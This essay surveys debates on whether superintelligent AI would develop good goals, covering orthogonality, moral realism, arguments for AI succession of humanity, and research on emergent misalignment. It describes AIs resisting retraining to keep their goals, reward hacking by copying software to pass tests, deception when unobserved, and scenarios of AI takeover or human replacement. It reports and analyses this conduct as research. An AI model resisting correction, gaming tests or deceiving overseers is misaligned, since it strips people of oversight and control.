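Parfit held that some reasons don't depend on what anyone wants. On his view, the man in the Tuesday example has a reason to avoid agony next Tuesday even though he doesn't care about it. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it can take people to conclusions they never meant to reach. People who defend their conduct to others have to give reasons the others could accept, and they may then notice that they have no good reason to count outsiders' interests for less than their own group's. A better reasoner might go further.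 But Singer's argument starts with people who need to justify themselves to one another, and a superintelligence might not need anyone's agreement.

There is some historical evidence that clever people are better at ethics. In a post about his paper, Dung recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. The most striking exception Dung mentions is Werner Heisenberg, but Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were much keener supporters of Hitler. Many scientists also had reasons to oppose the regime that were unrelated to their intelligence, because the Nazis persecuted them.

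The philosopher Peter Railton has a more systematic argument, which Dung also discusses. Psychopaths often have other cognitive problems, and Railton suggests that people learn to notice morally important things partly through the same abilities they use to notice other important things. If the same is true of AI, a system that became very capable would normally develop moral abilities too, and engineers couldn't easily remove them without damaging its other abilities. Railton's argument is compatible with the weak claim but counts against the strong one.

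Dung replies that Railton's argument is about ability, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever written without wanting to act on their conclusions.

### One word with two meanings

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. When pessimists say that superintelligence would be out of human control, they mean *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater. Their claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is instead about *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone has already set. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but that the argument combining them is invalid because the meaning of "intelligence" changes from one to the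 other.

They then ask whether instrumental intelligence alone could be dangerous. Chess programs play far better than people and harm nobody, because they process only the game. To threaten humanity, such a program would have to take into account the electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. But an agent that can reason about things beyond the game should also be able to ask whether chess is worth so much trouble. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

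Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Pessimists expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps to rob a bank to bribe its opponent. But they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason to expect the earlier reasoning but not this.

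Häggström answers that the AI could consider any thought a human can, but a more intelligent agent is also better at rejecting false ones. Nobody expects a superintelligence to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is false when both lead to the same number of wins, and the AI would be intelligent enough to reject it.

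He also thinks an agent can do all its wider thinking in the service of a single goal. One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports him. They compare a foot soldier, who only looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who can see that losing a particular battle is better. But the general gives up the battle to win the war, so her goal stays the same when she changes her plan.

Häggström answers the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence", because instrumental intelligence can be dangerous if it covers enough subjects. But he assumes that "better" can only mean "better for the agent's goal", which moral realists deny.

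### Why an agent would keep its goals

Müller and Cannon consider four reasons why a superintelligence might not end up with better goals:

- It can't reflect on its goals.
- It can reflect on them but doesn't.
- It reflects on them but never revises them.
- It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones.

They find all of these implausible, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

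Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since anything that couldn't do so wouldn't be a superintelligence. He also agrees that it would act on any new goals, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals. People seem to do this more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it more than people, but the frequency may depend on how engineers design it.

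His main argument is that it would hardly ever revise its final goal. Suppose an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would still have its old goal while deciding, so it would judge each option by how many paperclips would result. Protecting ecosystems would result in fewer, so the AI would keep its goal. The malaria AI described earlier would resist retraining for the same reason.

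The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't rise above such a narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", rather than simply to make paperclips. He later conceded that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable, narrow goal, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

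The AI would still switch if switching led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI captures it, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip AI compares the two outcomes and rewrites its goal.

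Even this depends on how much the AI believes the threat. For example, an AI that could make 10²⁰ paperclips if the stronger AI was bluffing should refuse the offer if it thinks the chance of a bluff is above one in a thousand. Häggström adds that the example may not work under a newer theory of rational choice, developed partly to help agents resist this kind of blackmail. In any case, an AI that accepts changes its goal because of the offer and learns nothing about what is worth wanting.

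Bostrom gives some less dramatic exceptions. An AI might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others who can read its code will trust it. It might already want to become compassionate. Or it might drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and almost never affects its decisions.

People seem to change their goals more freely. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to end up loving it. Häggström thinks people are flexible partly because they are confused about what they want. He says the closest human equivalent to the paperclip AI's dedication is that of a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. Dung suggests that a person's real final goals may be basic drives such as hunger, which people don't revise either. But hunger strikers override that drive, often for moral reasons.

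The paperclip argument shows what an agent with one clear goal would choose, but not that an advanced AI will have such a goal or could prevent every change to its goals. Developers can retrain a system without asking it. If an AI had many vague, conflicting aims, it would have no fixed standard for judging a change to its goals. It would have to work out what it wanted, and moral arguments might affect the answer.

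### Four conditions

If moral realism is true, there may be a standard of "better" that doesn't depend on the AI's present goal, but the AI might not care about it. Häggström imagines that the true morality is the Ten Commandments. The Go-playing AI could work out that killing everyone would break them many times and do it anyway, because it cares about Go and not the Commandments.

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that moral truths exist, that a superintelligent AI would discover them, and that its motive to obey them would override its other motives. He doubts that all three parts hold but doesn't rule it out. If they do, his argument that the AI would keep its goal fails. Even then, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival.

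Häggström doesn't estimate how likely these conditions are, but invented figures can illustrate how they combine. Suppose there is a 60% chance that moral truths exist, a 60% chance that a superintelligence would learn them if they do, a 40% chance that it would obey them if it learned them, and a 70% chance that they favour people. The chance that all four conditions hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 10%. Someone who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 20% should then lower it to about 18%.

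| Chance of each condition, if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all four hold | A 20% risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 40% and 70% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% each | 66% | 7% |
| 95% each | 81% | 4% |
| 99% each | 96% | 0.8% |

A reader who is 90% confident of each of the four conditions for safety can cut a 20% risk to about 7%, which is a big improvement but still far too high. Getting the risk below 1% would require nearly 99% confidence in every condition. Small doubts about each condition add up, just as they do in an argument for doom with five premises.

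The table may also be too optimistic. An AI could become dangerous before it had learned much ethics. The 18% figure leaves out any added risk from an AI obeying a morality that doesn't favour people. If obeying such a morality always led to catastrophe, the total risk with the figures in the first row would be about 21%, higher than if there were no chance of the AI discovering moral truth and acting on it.

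### Are there moral truths, and could an AI find them?

Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65% of those who specialise in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accept or lean towards moral realism, and 26% accept or lean towards anti-realism. So 60% is a reasonable figure for the first condition. But this poll is weaker evidence than a poll of doctors about a drug, because metaethicists have no trials to show whether the majority is usually right. People who find moral truth believable may also be more likely to specialise in metaethics.

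A person can reject moral realism and still care about extinction. Müller and Cannon suggest that a relativist could only call extinction a risk "in my ethics" and could not discuss whether another view is better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He mentions the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects this kind of realism but is just as certain as the realists that stamping on babies is wrong.

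One common argument against moral realism comes from evolution. Sharon Street gave a well-known version in 2006. Parents who loved their children left more descendants, so natural selection would have favoured that love whether or not any moral truth required it. If independent moral truths exist, it would be a remarkable coincidence for feelings that arose this way to match them. Realists could say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, but biologists can explain the feelings without mentioning any.

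Realists reply that evolution didn't prepare people for calculus either, yet people discovered it by reasoning. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that natural selection wouldn't favour the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because that belief requires people to help strangers as much as their relatives. They think people reached the belief by reasoning. Another explanation for it is that large societies did better when they taught strangers to cooperate.

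The argument from evolution makes our moral feelings weaker evidence for moral truths, but it doesn't prove that there are none. An AI could in principle provide better evidence. If a system that had never seen human writing arrived at something like Singer's principle, moral realism would look more likely. Current chatbots can't provide this evidence, because their training data includes the work of moral philosophers.

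Even if there are moral truths, an AI might not be able to find them. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares ethics with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all accept the same correct proof. If moral truths are like that, she thinks there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about them.

But a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and nothing similar exists for ethics. Mathematicians also start from axioms, and some have built consistent geometries on axioms that contradict Euclid's. Similarly, two AIs could reason without error from different starting points and arrive at different moralities.

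Parfit was more hopeful. He thought non-religious ethics was still very young, and he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree. If he was right, a superintelligence might quickly finish working out what morality requires. But many philosophers who support those theories don't accept his versions of them.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung reports that 41% of metaethicists accept or lean towards moral internalism and 45% towards *moral externalism*, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at all inclined to avoid it. Externalists often mention the *amoralist*. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives her students wise advice, but has no wish to follow any of it. Some psychopaths may be amoralists.

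Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she makes sincere moral judgements, because they think she doesn't really mean the moral words she uses or doesn't fully understand them. Dung argues that internalism therefore offers no protection from a superintelligence. If one said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist could deny that its moral judgement was sincere, but everyone would still be dead.

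Dung's reply seems right to me, and it makes the third condition much harder to meet. The hope requires a claim about what would cause a machine to act, but internalism is usually a claim about which statements count as moral judgements. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or rational, or can be outweighed by other motives. For example, someone can sincerely believe that she ought to give more to charity and still buy a new car.

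The 40% in the example is therefore generous, because it is close to the share of metaethicists who accept any form of internalism. If the chance that the AI would obey is only 10%, the chance that all four conditions hold is about 2.5%, and the 20% risk falls only to 19.5%. We also can't simply multiply the survey's figures for realism and internalism, because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

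Engineers could try to supply the missing motive by building an AI whose goal is to find out what is right and do it. This plan doesn't depend on internalism, but it does require that there be some moral truth to find. The engineers would also have to give the AI exactly the goal they intended, which is the alignment problem again.

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, thinks designers shouldn't count on a superintelligence discovering moral truth and acting on it. He argues that wrongly trusting an unsafe design is much worse than wrongly rejecting a safe one. In his example of what could go wrong, Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. Giving Alice the cake and Bob the pie would easily satisfy both. But an AI that had mistaken the Golden Rule for a moral fact might reason that Alice doesn't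 want others to have cake, so she must not really want it herself, and conclude the same about Bob and pie. Neither would then get what they wanted.

Worley recommends that designers leave open whether moral facts exist. Their AI could start with a rule that Alice and Bob both accept, such as fairness, and revise it if it found good evidence for a moral truth. This is safer than assuming that moral facts exist, but an AI that could change its mind about morality might also reach conclusions that horrified its makers.

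### Learning morality from people

Most of these arguments are about an AI that starts with a strange goal and has to reason its way to morality. But language models learn moral concepts from human writing, as Carlsmith points out, so a future system might start with something close to human values instead of having to discover them.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, which absorb human values along with human knowledge. He thinks an intelligence without such values couldn't cope with the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which mattered (the *frame problem*). He also argues that no physical computer could calculate how good every possible outcome would be.

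Heylighen is right that a planner needs some way to ignore what doesn't matter, but it needn't be a moral one. A fraudster is very good at noticing what matters to his victims. He doesn't need to measure every outcome completely, because he can achieve a lot by looking for whatever brings in more money.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more modestly that we should not assume a superintelligence would understand morality or instructions so poorly that it would give everyone tumours to speed up research into a cure for cancer. The paper reports that a chatbot refused this plan when it was suggested, and gave moral reasons. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) likewise treats a model's good answers to dilemmas from science fiction as evidence against orthogonality. Such answers show that a model understands morality, but not that it would act on it.

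Still, training on human writing counts against the strong claim. If such training makes concern for people easier to produce than an obsession with paperclips, real AI systems will be much more likely to have decent goals than minds picked at random. This hope doesn't depend on moral realism, and values learned from people are likely to favour people. But the AI must adopt those values, and human writing contains a lot of cruelty as well as kindness.

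### Several places to end up

Häggström describes a range of possibilities between a superintelligence keeping its original goal and finding the one true morality, the two outcomes the debate often assumes are the only ones. Using an idea from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, he imagines an AI's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects, and asks where it could stop.

If the orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence that revises its goals could settle on almost any goals. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, it would always settle on the same ones. It might also never settle. Or there might be a limited number of stable sets of goals, each reached from starting goals similar to it. Depending on its starting goals, the superintelligence might then end up respecting people or treating them as raw material.

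In that case, engineers wouldn't have to specify human values perfectly. They would only need to give the AI starting values from which its own reflection would lead to the right ones. But if those starting values were near the boundary of the suitable range, a small mistake could lead the AI to the wrong values, and nobody knows where the boundaries are. Häggström offers this only as a possibility. A useful experiment would be to let AI systems with slightly different values revise them repeatedly and see whether they become more alike. If they did, researchers would still have to find out whether the systems were getting closer to a moral truth or to a habit they had all learned in training.

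### Natural alignment

Sekatskaya calls it *natural alignment* when an AI comes to share human morality, or keeps it, without anyone forcing it to. This could happen either because the AI discovers moral truth or through *convergent evolution*, the process that gave sharks and dolphins similar bodies although they aren't closely related. She thinks that any group of intelligent beings that need one another would adopt some of the same rules. For instance, a group that let its members kill one another wouldn't last long. If she is right, AI could have some human-like morality even if moral realism is false.

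But a rule against killing members of a group protects only those members. Humans have elaborate rules for treating one another, yet they kill billions of farm animals every year. An AI that needed other AIs but not people might develop an excellent morality that didn't protect people. Sekatskaya accepts that this kind of alignment depends on cooperation continuing to benefit everyone involved.

She also asks why a superintelligence that could rewrite itself wouldn't delete its concern for humanity once that concern got in its way. She answers by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because they care about babies now.

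An agent judges a change of goal by the goals it already has, so a kind agent would want to stay kind, just as a paperclip maximiser would want to go on making paperclips. Pessimists who rely on the stability of goals should accept this. The AI's starting values are therefore very important, because an AI that really cared about people might protect that concern better than its makers could.

Sekatskaya doesn't think companies will get such an AI by force. She argues that an AI that has to accept a set of values or face retraining will treat them as outside constraints and pretend to agree. She thinks natural alignment requires an AI to identify with its values, have a stable character, and have legal rights, including protection from changes it hasn't consented to. Even then, an AI that discovered a moral truth might be obliged to disobey instructions that conflicted with that truth.

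The right to refuse changes is the riskiest part of her proposal. It would help preserve an AI's values if they were good, but if developers had made a mistake, it would stop them from correcting it. An AI that was only pretending to care about people would also have a strong reason to ask for this right. Developers would need a reliable way to tell whether an AI's values were good before granting it.

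## Whether an objective morality would favour human survival

On many moral views, a superintelligence that discovered moral truth and obeyed it would spare people. If people have a right to life that nobody may override for a greater good, such an AI would have to let them live, even if it could put the Earth to better use. But some views that philosophers take seriously would give the same AI a reason to replace people.

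### If only pleasure matters

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how an AI built to do what is right would act if *hedonistic utilitarianism* were true. On this theory, an act is right only if no other possible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering.

Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. They use much of their energy for other things, such as seeing and keeping their balance, and they need bodies that eat and sleep. The AI could produce far more pleasure from the same matter by turning it into *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It would therefore have a moral reason to convert everything it could reach, including us. Everyone would die even though the engineers had given the AI exactly the goal they intended.

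Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, describes a bleaker case, in which every sentient being always suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible world would then contain no sentient beings, and the AI would try to exterminate them all. Most people say they are happy, but Häggström thinks evolution may have given us false beliefs about this. Even if it has, his case requires that nobody could build a mind that enjoys more than it suffers, which is much harder to believe.

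### One galaxy for humans

Bostrom is reluctant to accept the sacrifice and suggests a compromise. The AI could turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals. This would reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion, because a hundred billion other galaxies would still produce as much as possible. He thinks someone could choose this and still give morality great weight.

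Häggström doesn't see how the fate of other galaxies could be relevant to the choice, since it affects only the Milky Way. Under the compromise, perhaps 10²⁴ beings would live well there, instead of the 10⁴⁵ even happier ones that could have lived there. By utilitarian standards, that would be far worse than everything people have ever done to one another. He compares Bostrom's argument about fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Yet he shares Bostrom's preference for the compromise and isn't sure what he would do himself.

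A commenter under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015) found this objection inhuman. He argued that people who had filled the universe with more good than anyone had imagined could surely keep one galaxy, and that they might be more likely to build such an AI properly if it left them something.

By ordinary standards, a woman who gives 99% of her income to famine relief and spends the rest on her children gives morality great weight, even if the last 1% could have saved more lives. Häggström is right that a strict utilitarian can't accept this, and the AI in Bostrom's example is a strict utilitarian, so it would want the last galaxy too. Engineers could secure the compromise only by building an AI that didn't fully obey the true morality. If every superintelligence came to obey that morality, whatever goal it started with, they couldn't build such an AI.

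### Minds that live better than people

The problem remains if we reject hedonism. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. They could run faster, cost less and copy themselves. If well-being means getting what you want, engineers could build minds with strong desires that take few resources to satisfy. If it includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of those too.

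Even ordinary political principles could then deprive people of income and political power. Suppose a government fund can pay eight billion people $1,000 a month each. If a trillion digital minds had an equal claim, everyone would get about $8 a month, which might be plenty for a digital mind but not enough for a person. The digital minds would also have a huge majority in any election.

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that people should be willing to make way for such minds. Shiller, a philosopher, starts from the common belief that it is wrong to ruin the climate for our own gain. A different climate policy would change who met whom and therefore who was born, so the people who suffered from the warming would not have existed without it. Most people still think causing the warming would be wrong. Shiller concludes that we have reasons to care how well future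 lives go, whoever lives them. He sees no good way to accept a duty not to make those lives worse while denying any reason to make them much better at a small sacrifice to ourselves.

Shiller then assumes that people will be able to build conscious minds without human failings such as cruelty, ageing and hopeless desires. The land and energy that support a human life could support better artificial ones. He concludes that "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species" would be to let our numbers dwindle and have artificial children instead. He rules out force and suicide, and leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

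He considers the objection that struggle and imperfection make lives better. He answers that designers could include the most valuable imperfections, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Others value humanity as part of the world's diversity, and he replies that a few small human communities would be enough for that.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that we would give up little. Shiller points out that the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. But many people want their own children and grandchildren, and hope that their language or religion will outlast them. Giving that up isn't a small sacrifice for them, and the principle requires sacrifices only when they are comparatively small.

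### Special obligations and doubts about consciousness

One reply to arguments for replacement is that we owe more to people who exist than to digital minds we could create. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was, "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." In its strict form, this view implies that nobody has a reason to protect future generations from climate change, which few people accept. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that this reply stops working once digital minds exist, because they would then be existing people too. For anyone who relies on it, the main question is therefore whether to create them at all.

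Another reply is that people are morally permitted to favour those close to them, as parents favour their children and states favour their citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend racism. This reply also may not justify favouring humans in every case, since someone could be closer to an AI they work with every day than to a stranger on another continent.

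People might also doubt that AIs can be conscious. If AIs can't be, a universe full of hedonium would contain no pleasure, and replacing humanity would destroy everything a hedonist values. Shiller assumes that artificial consciousness is possible, but calls it very reasonable to think that we could never know whether we had created it.

Doubt about whether the new minds would be conscious wouldn't necessarily stop a utilitarian who maximises expected value from favouring replacement. If there were a 1% chance that they were conscious, and they would then have a thousand times as much well-being as humans, replacement would still produce ten times as much expected well-being. But extinction is permanent, while a delay would give researchers time to learn more about consciousness, so even that utilitarian would usually have good reason to wait.

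### Succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says people should prepare for AI to succeed them. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The article also says that the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea of AI succeeding humanity to the computer scientists Hans Moravec, writing in 1988, and Marvin Minsky, in 1994.

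Sutton gave his reasons in an interview with Patel. According to erin-1919's summary on a personal blog, he argues that humanity has no unified way to stop AI development, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will then probably build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent systems will gain influence over time. He sees this as part of the universe's transition from life that reproduces to designed intelligence, and he thinks people augmented with AI could be among humanity's successors.

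These steps support a prediction, though an uncertain one, because governments might agree to stop. They don't show that the result would be good. A virus may spread because it is well adapted, and doctors still resist it. Sutton's case therefore needs a separate claim about value, and he has made a conditional one. When asked about extinction, he said it would be "OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

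### The charge against AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks argues that such ideas already endanger humanity because people who hold them work at AI companies. He worries more about utilitarians than about people like Sutton who talk about evolution, because utilitarians sound compassionate and have more influence. He cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive.

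Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the influential utilitarians he names would endorse extinction, and that they may prefer something like Bostrom's compromise. But he doubts that anyone could control the outcome so precisely. For example, voters might decide to keep humans in charge permanently. A utilitarian employee might then help an AI take power, accepting some risk of extinction, because they thought that AIs would govern better and that human rule would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of well-being.

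The evidence for the charge is thin. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates, and much of Hendrycks's case about particular companies rests on people's links, including friendships and marriages, to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Those links don't show how these people would act. Utilitarians also need alignment to succeed, because a misaligned AI might create no happy minds. The more realistic danger is that someone trusts an AI's values too early.

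His argument about democracy is stronger. Even if utilitarianism were true, a few employees would have no right to gamble with everyone else's lives. Shiller's argument does not support them, since he opposes imposing replacement on anyone.

Hendrycks recommends *Eigenism*, the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This would usually protect humans from replacement, but it has the same weakness as other appeals to closeness, which is that a lonely person's closest connection might be an AI.

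### Surviving is not enough

William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, includes extinction and AI takeover among the catastrophes to avoid, but argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that avoiding them may secure only a small part of the future's potential value. For example, a rich and peaceful society might depend on billions of digital workers who suffer without anyone noticing.

He illustrates this with figures close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but a surviving civilisation would on average achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. The other rows of the table repeat the calculation for Irving's 50% risk of extinction and for a more hopeful view of the future.

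| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from removing all risk to survival | Gain from making surviving futures as good as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% |

The result depends much more on the 10% than on the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that a free and prosperous society on Earth would achieve most of what matters should use something like the last row and put survival first. MacAskill also admits that nobody knows how much people can do to improve the long-term future, so he ranks the two kinds of work as roughly equal priorities.

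MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare a near-best future to an island that a ship is trying to reach. If the island is large, the crew may land there without navigating well. If it is small, humanity could still reach it if most people came to hold the right moral view and acted on it, or perhaps if only some did and they traded with the rest. For instance, people who wanted a good life near home might give up distant galaxies to people with grander plans, much as in Bostrom's compromise.

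Moral convergence therefore matters a great deal to MacAskill's argument. If people who had time to reflect would all discover the same moral truth and follow it, survival would be nearly enough for a good future, because our descendants could correct our mistakes. He thinks such convergence is unlikely.

MacAskill says his argument doesn't require moral realism. An anti-realist can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. But two people might reflect perfectly and still want different things, so a future nearly ideal for one could be poor for the other. That makes trade and compromise more important for anti-realists. His practical advice applies to both realists and anti-realists. He wants a society that keeps its options open and lets many moral views flourish, and he thinks committing now to one vision of the ideal future, such as filling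 the universe with hedonium, would be a great mistake.

### If there are no moral truths

A forum post, *The AGI Optimist's Dilemma*, argues that nobody has good reason to fear AI, whether or not moral truths exist. If human lives have objective worth, a superintelligence should discover this and spare them. If they don't, the universe is no worse without people, so their extinction is "ultimately deeply unimportant".

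The first half assumes that an AI would act on what it learned, and that human lives would matter more than anything that could replace them. The second half is a version of the relativist problem that Müller and Cannon raise. One commenter answered it by writing, "Our survival need not be 'objectively' important to be important to us."

A father who stops believing in objective moral facts keeps feeding his daughter because he still loves her. He can want her to outlive him, vote for a government that will protect her and oppose companies that put her in danger, without believing that her survival is objectively good. The post's conclusion also contradicts its own assumption, because if there are no facts about what matters, it can't be a fact that extinction doesn't matter or that people shouldn't worry about it.

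Anti-realism does have a disadvantage here, because an anti-realist can't tell Sutton that he has overlooked a moral fact. They can challenge his predictions, ask whether he would accept the same reasoning about his own family, and appeal to values they share with him. If he still welcomed succession, they could only try to outvote him. But a realist might not persuade him either, since he could believe that the moral facts favour the machines.

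### What this means for building superintelligence

The table combines the two questions. The "no" row covers both an AI that ignores moral truths and a world that has none. In such a world, neither column strictly applies, and the outcome depends on the AI's goals and on what people want.

| | Moral truths favour human survival | Moral truths do not favour human survival |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral truths exist and the AI obeys them: yes** | Building superintelligence is much safer, even if alignment fails. The main danger is that an AI becomes powerful before it has learned enough ethics. | Alignment with human interests won't last, because the AI will abandon them once it learns the truth. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should not build it. |
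| **Moral truths exist and the AI obeys them: no** | Morality gives people a reason to protect humanity but doesn't restrain the AI. Developers should build it only if they can solve alignment. | Survival again depends on alignment. If developers can choose the AI's goals, they must also choose between what is good for humanity and what is morally best. |

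## Whether training gives AI the goals its makers intend

If intelligence alone doesn't produce good goals, a superintelligence's goals will depend mostly on how people train it. Researchers have no superintelligence to study, but they can find out what training does to existing models.

Companies train a language model in two main stages. First, they train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. To predict what a nurse or a murderer in a novel will say next, the model has to learn something about how nurses and murderers think. Developers then turn this general mimic into an assistant. They give it good answers to copy, and then use *reinforcement learning*, in which people, other AI systems or automatic tests score its attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, the method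 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped invent.

The score can reward the wrong thing, as with the cleaning robot that dumps dirt and picks it up again. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI exploits this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software but instead found a hole in the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward.

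MIRI points out that even a perfect score in training can be consistent with more than one goal. An agent that never cheated may have learned to write honest code, or only to avoid cheating where it might get caught. These goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent thinks nobody is checking.

### What one bad lesson teaches

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. So it seems to have mattered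 that the assistant in the training data was slipping flaws to users who hadn't asked for them.

OpenAI researchers repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They asked the resulting models 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for quick ways to make money. Training on subtly wrong advice made models slightly more misaligned than training on absurdly wrong advice.

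The effect also appeared when the researchers only rewarded a model for wrong answers, without giving it any to copy. Reward scores contain far less information than thousands of written answers, which suggests that the training brought out a bad character the model already had. Wang and colleagues searched for this character among 2.1 million patterns of activity inside GPT-4o and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They named the most important one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

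In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four other models and searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns. They found mostly stories about villains and domination. A plausible explanation is that models learn from such stories what sort of character gives harmful advice, and that rewarding the advice also brings out the character's other traits.

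Pessimists are right that training can teach a model something nobody intended. But these models learned to act like a familiar human villain, not to pursue an alien goal like the ones Yudkowsky expects. The effect of the insecure code was also easy to reverse, with about 200 harmless examples. That is reassuring only if developers notice the problem, and a superintelligence that acted like a human villain would be no safer than one with an alien goal.

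### Whether good conduct spreads too

If training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more broadly, training on good behaviour might also have broad effects. OpenAI has tested this on its own models. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on three.

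In one version, the extra conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking. When the researchers used varied conversations like those in the main experiment but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement. The improvement therefore came from rewarding good conduct, not from the subject matter.

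So good conduct does seem to spread, though the two experiments used different kinds of training. Betley's team taught one specific fault, while the health conversations covered a narrow subject but rewarded good behaviour in general. Plenty of bad behaviour also remained after the health training. On a test that gives models a chance to cheat at impossible coding tasks, the health-trained model scored 40%, up from 14%.

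Some of the improvement may come from caution, since the model trained on all the traits refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the ordinary model. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions both models answered. A harder problem is that models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. On 16 tests based on real users' conversations, the average gain was only 3.6 points. Those tests measure different things from the rest, so the comparison is rough, but 3.6 is probably a better guide than 9.1 to what users would notice.

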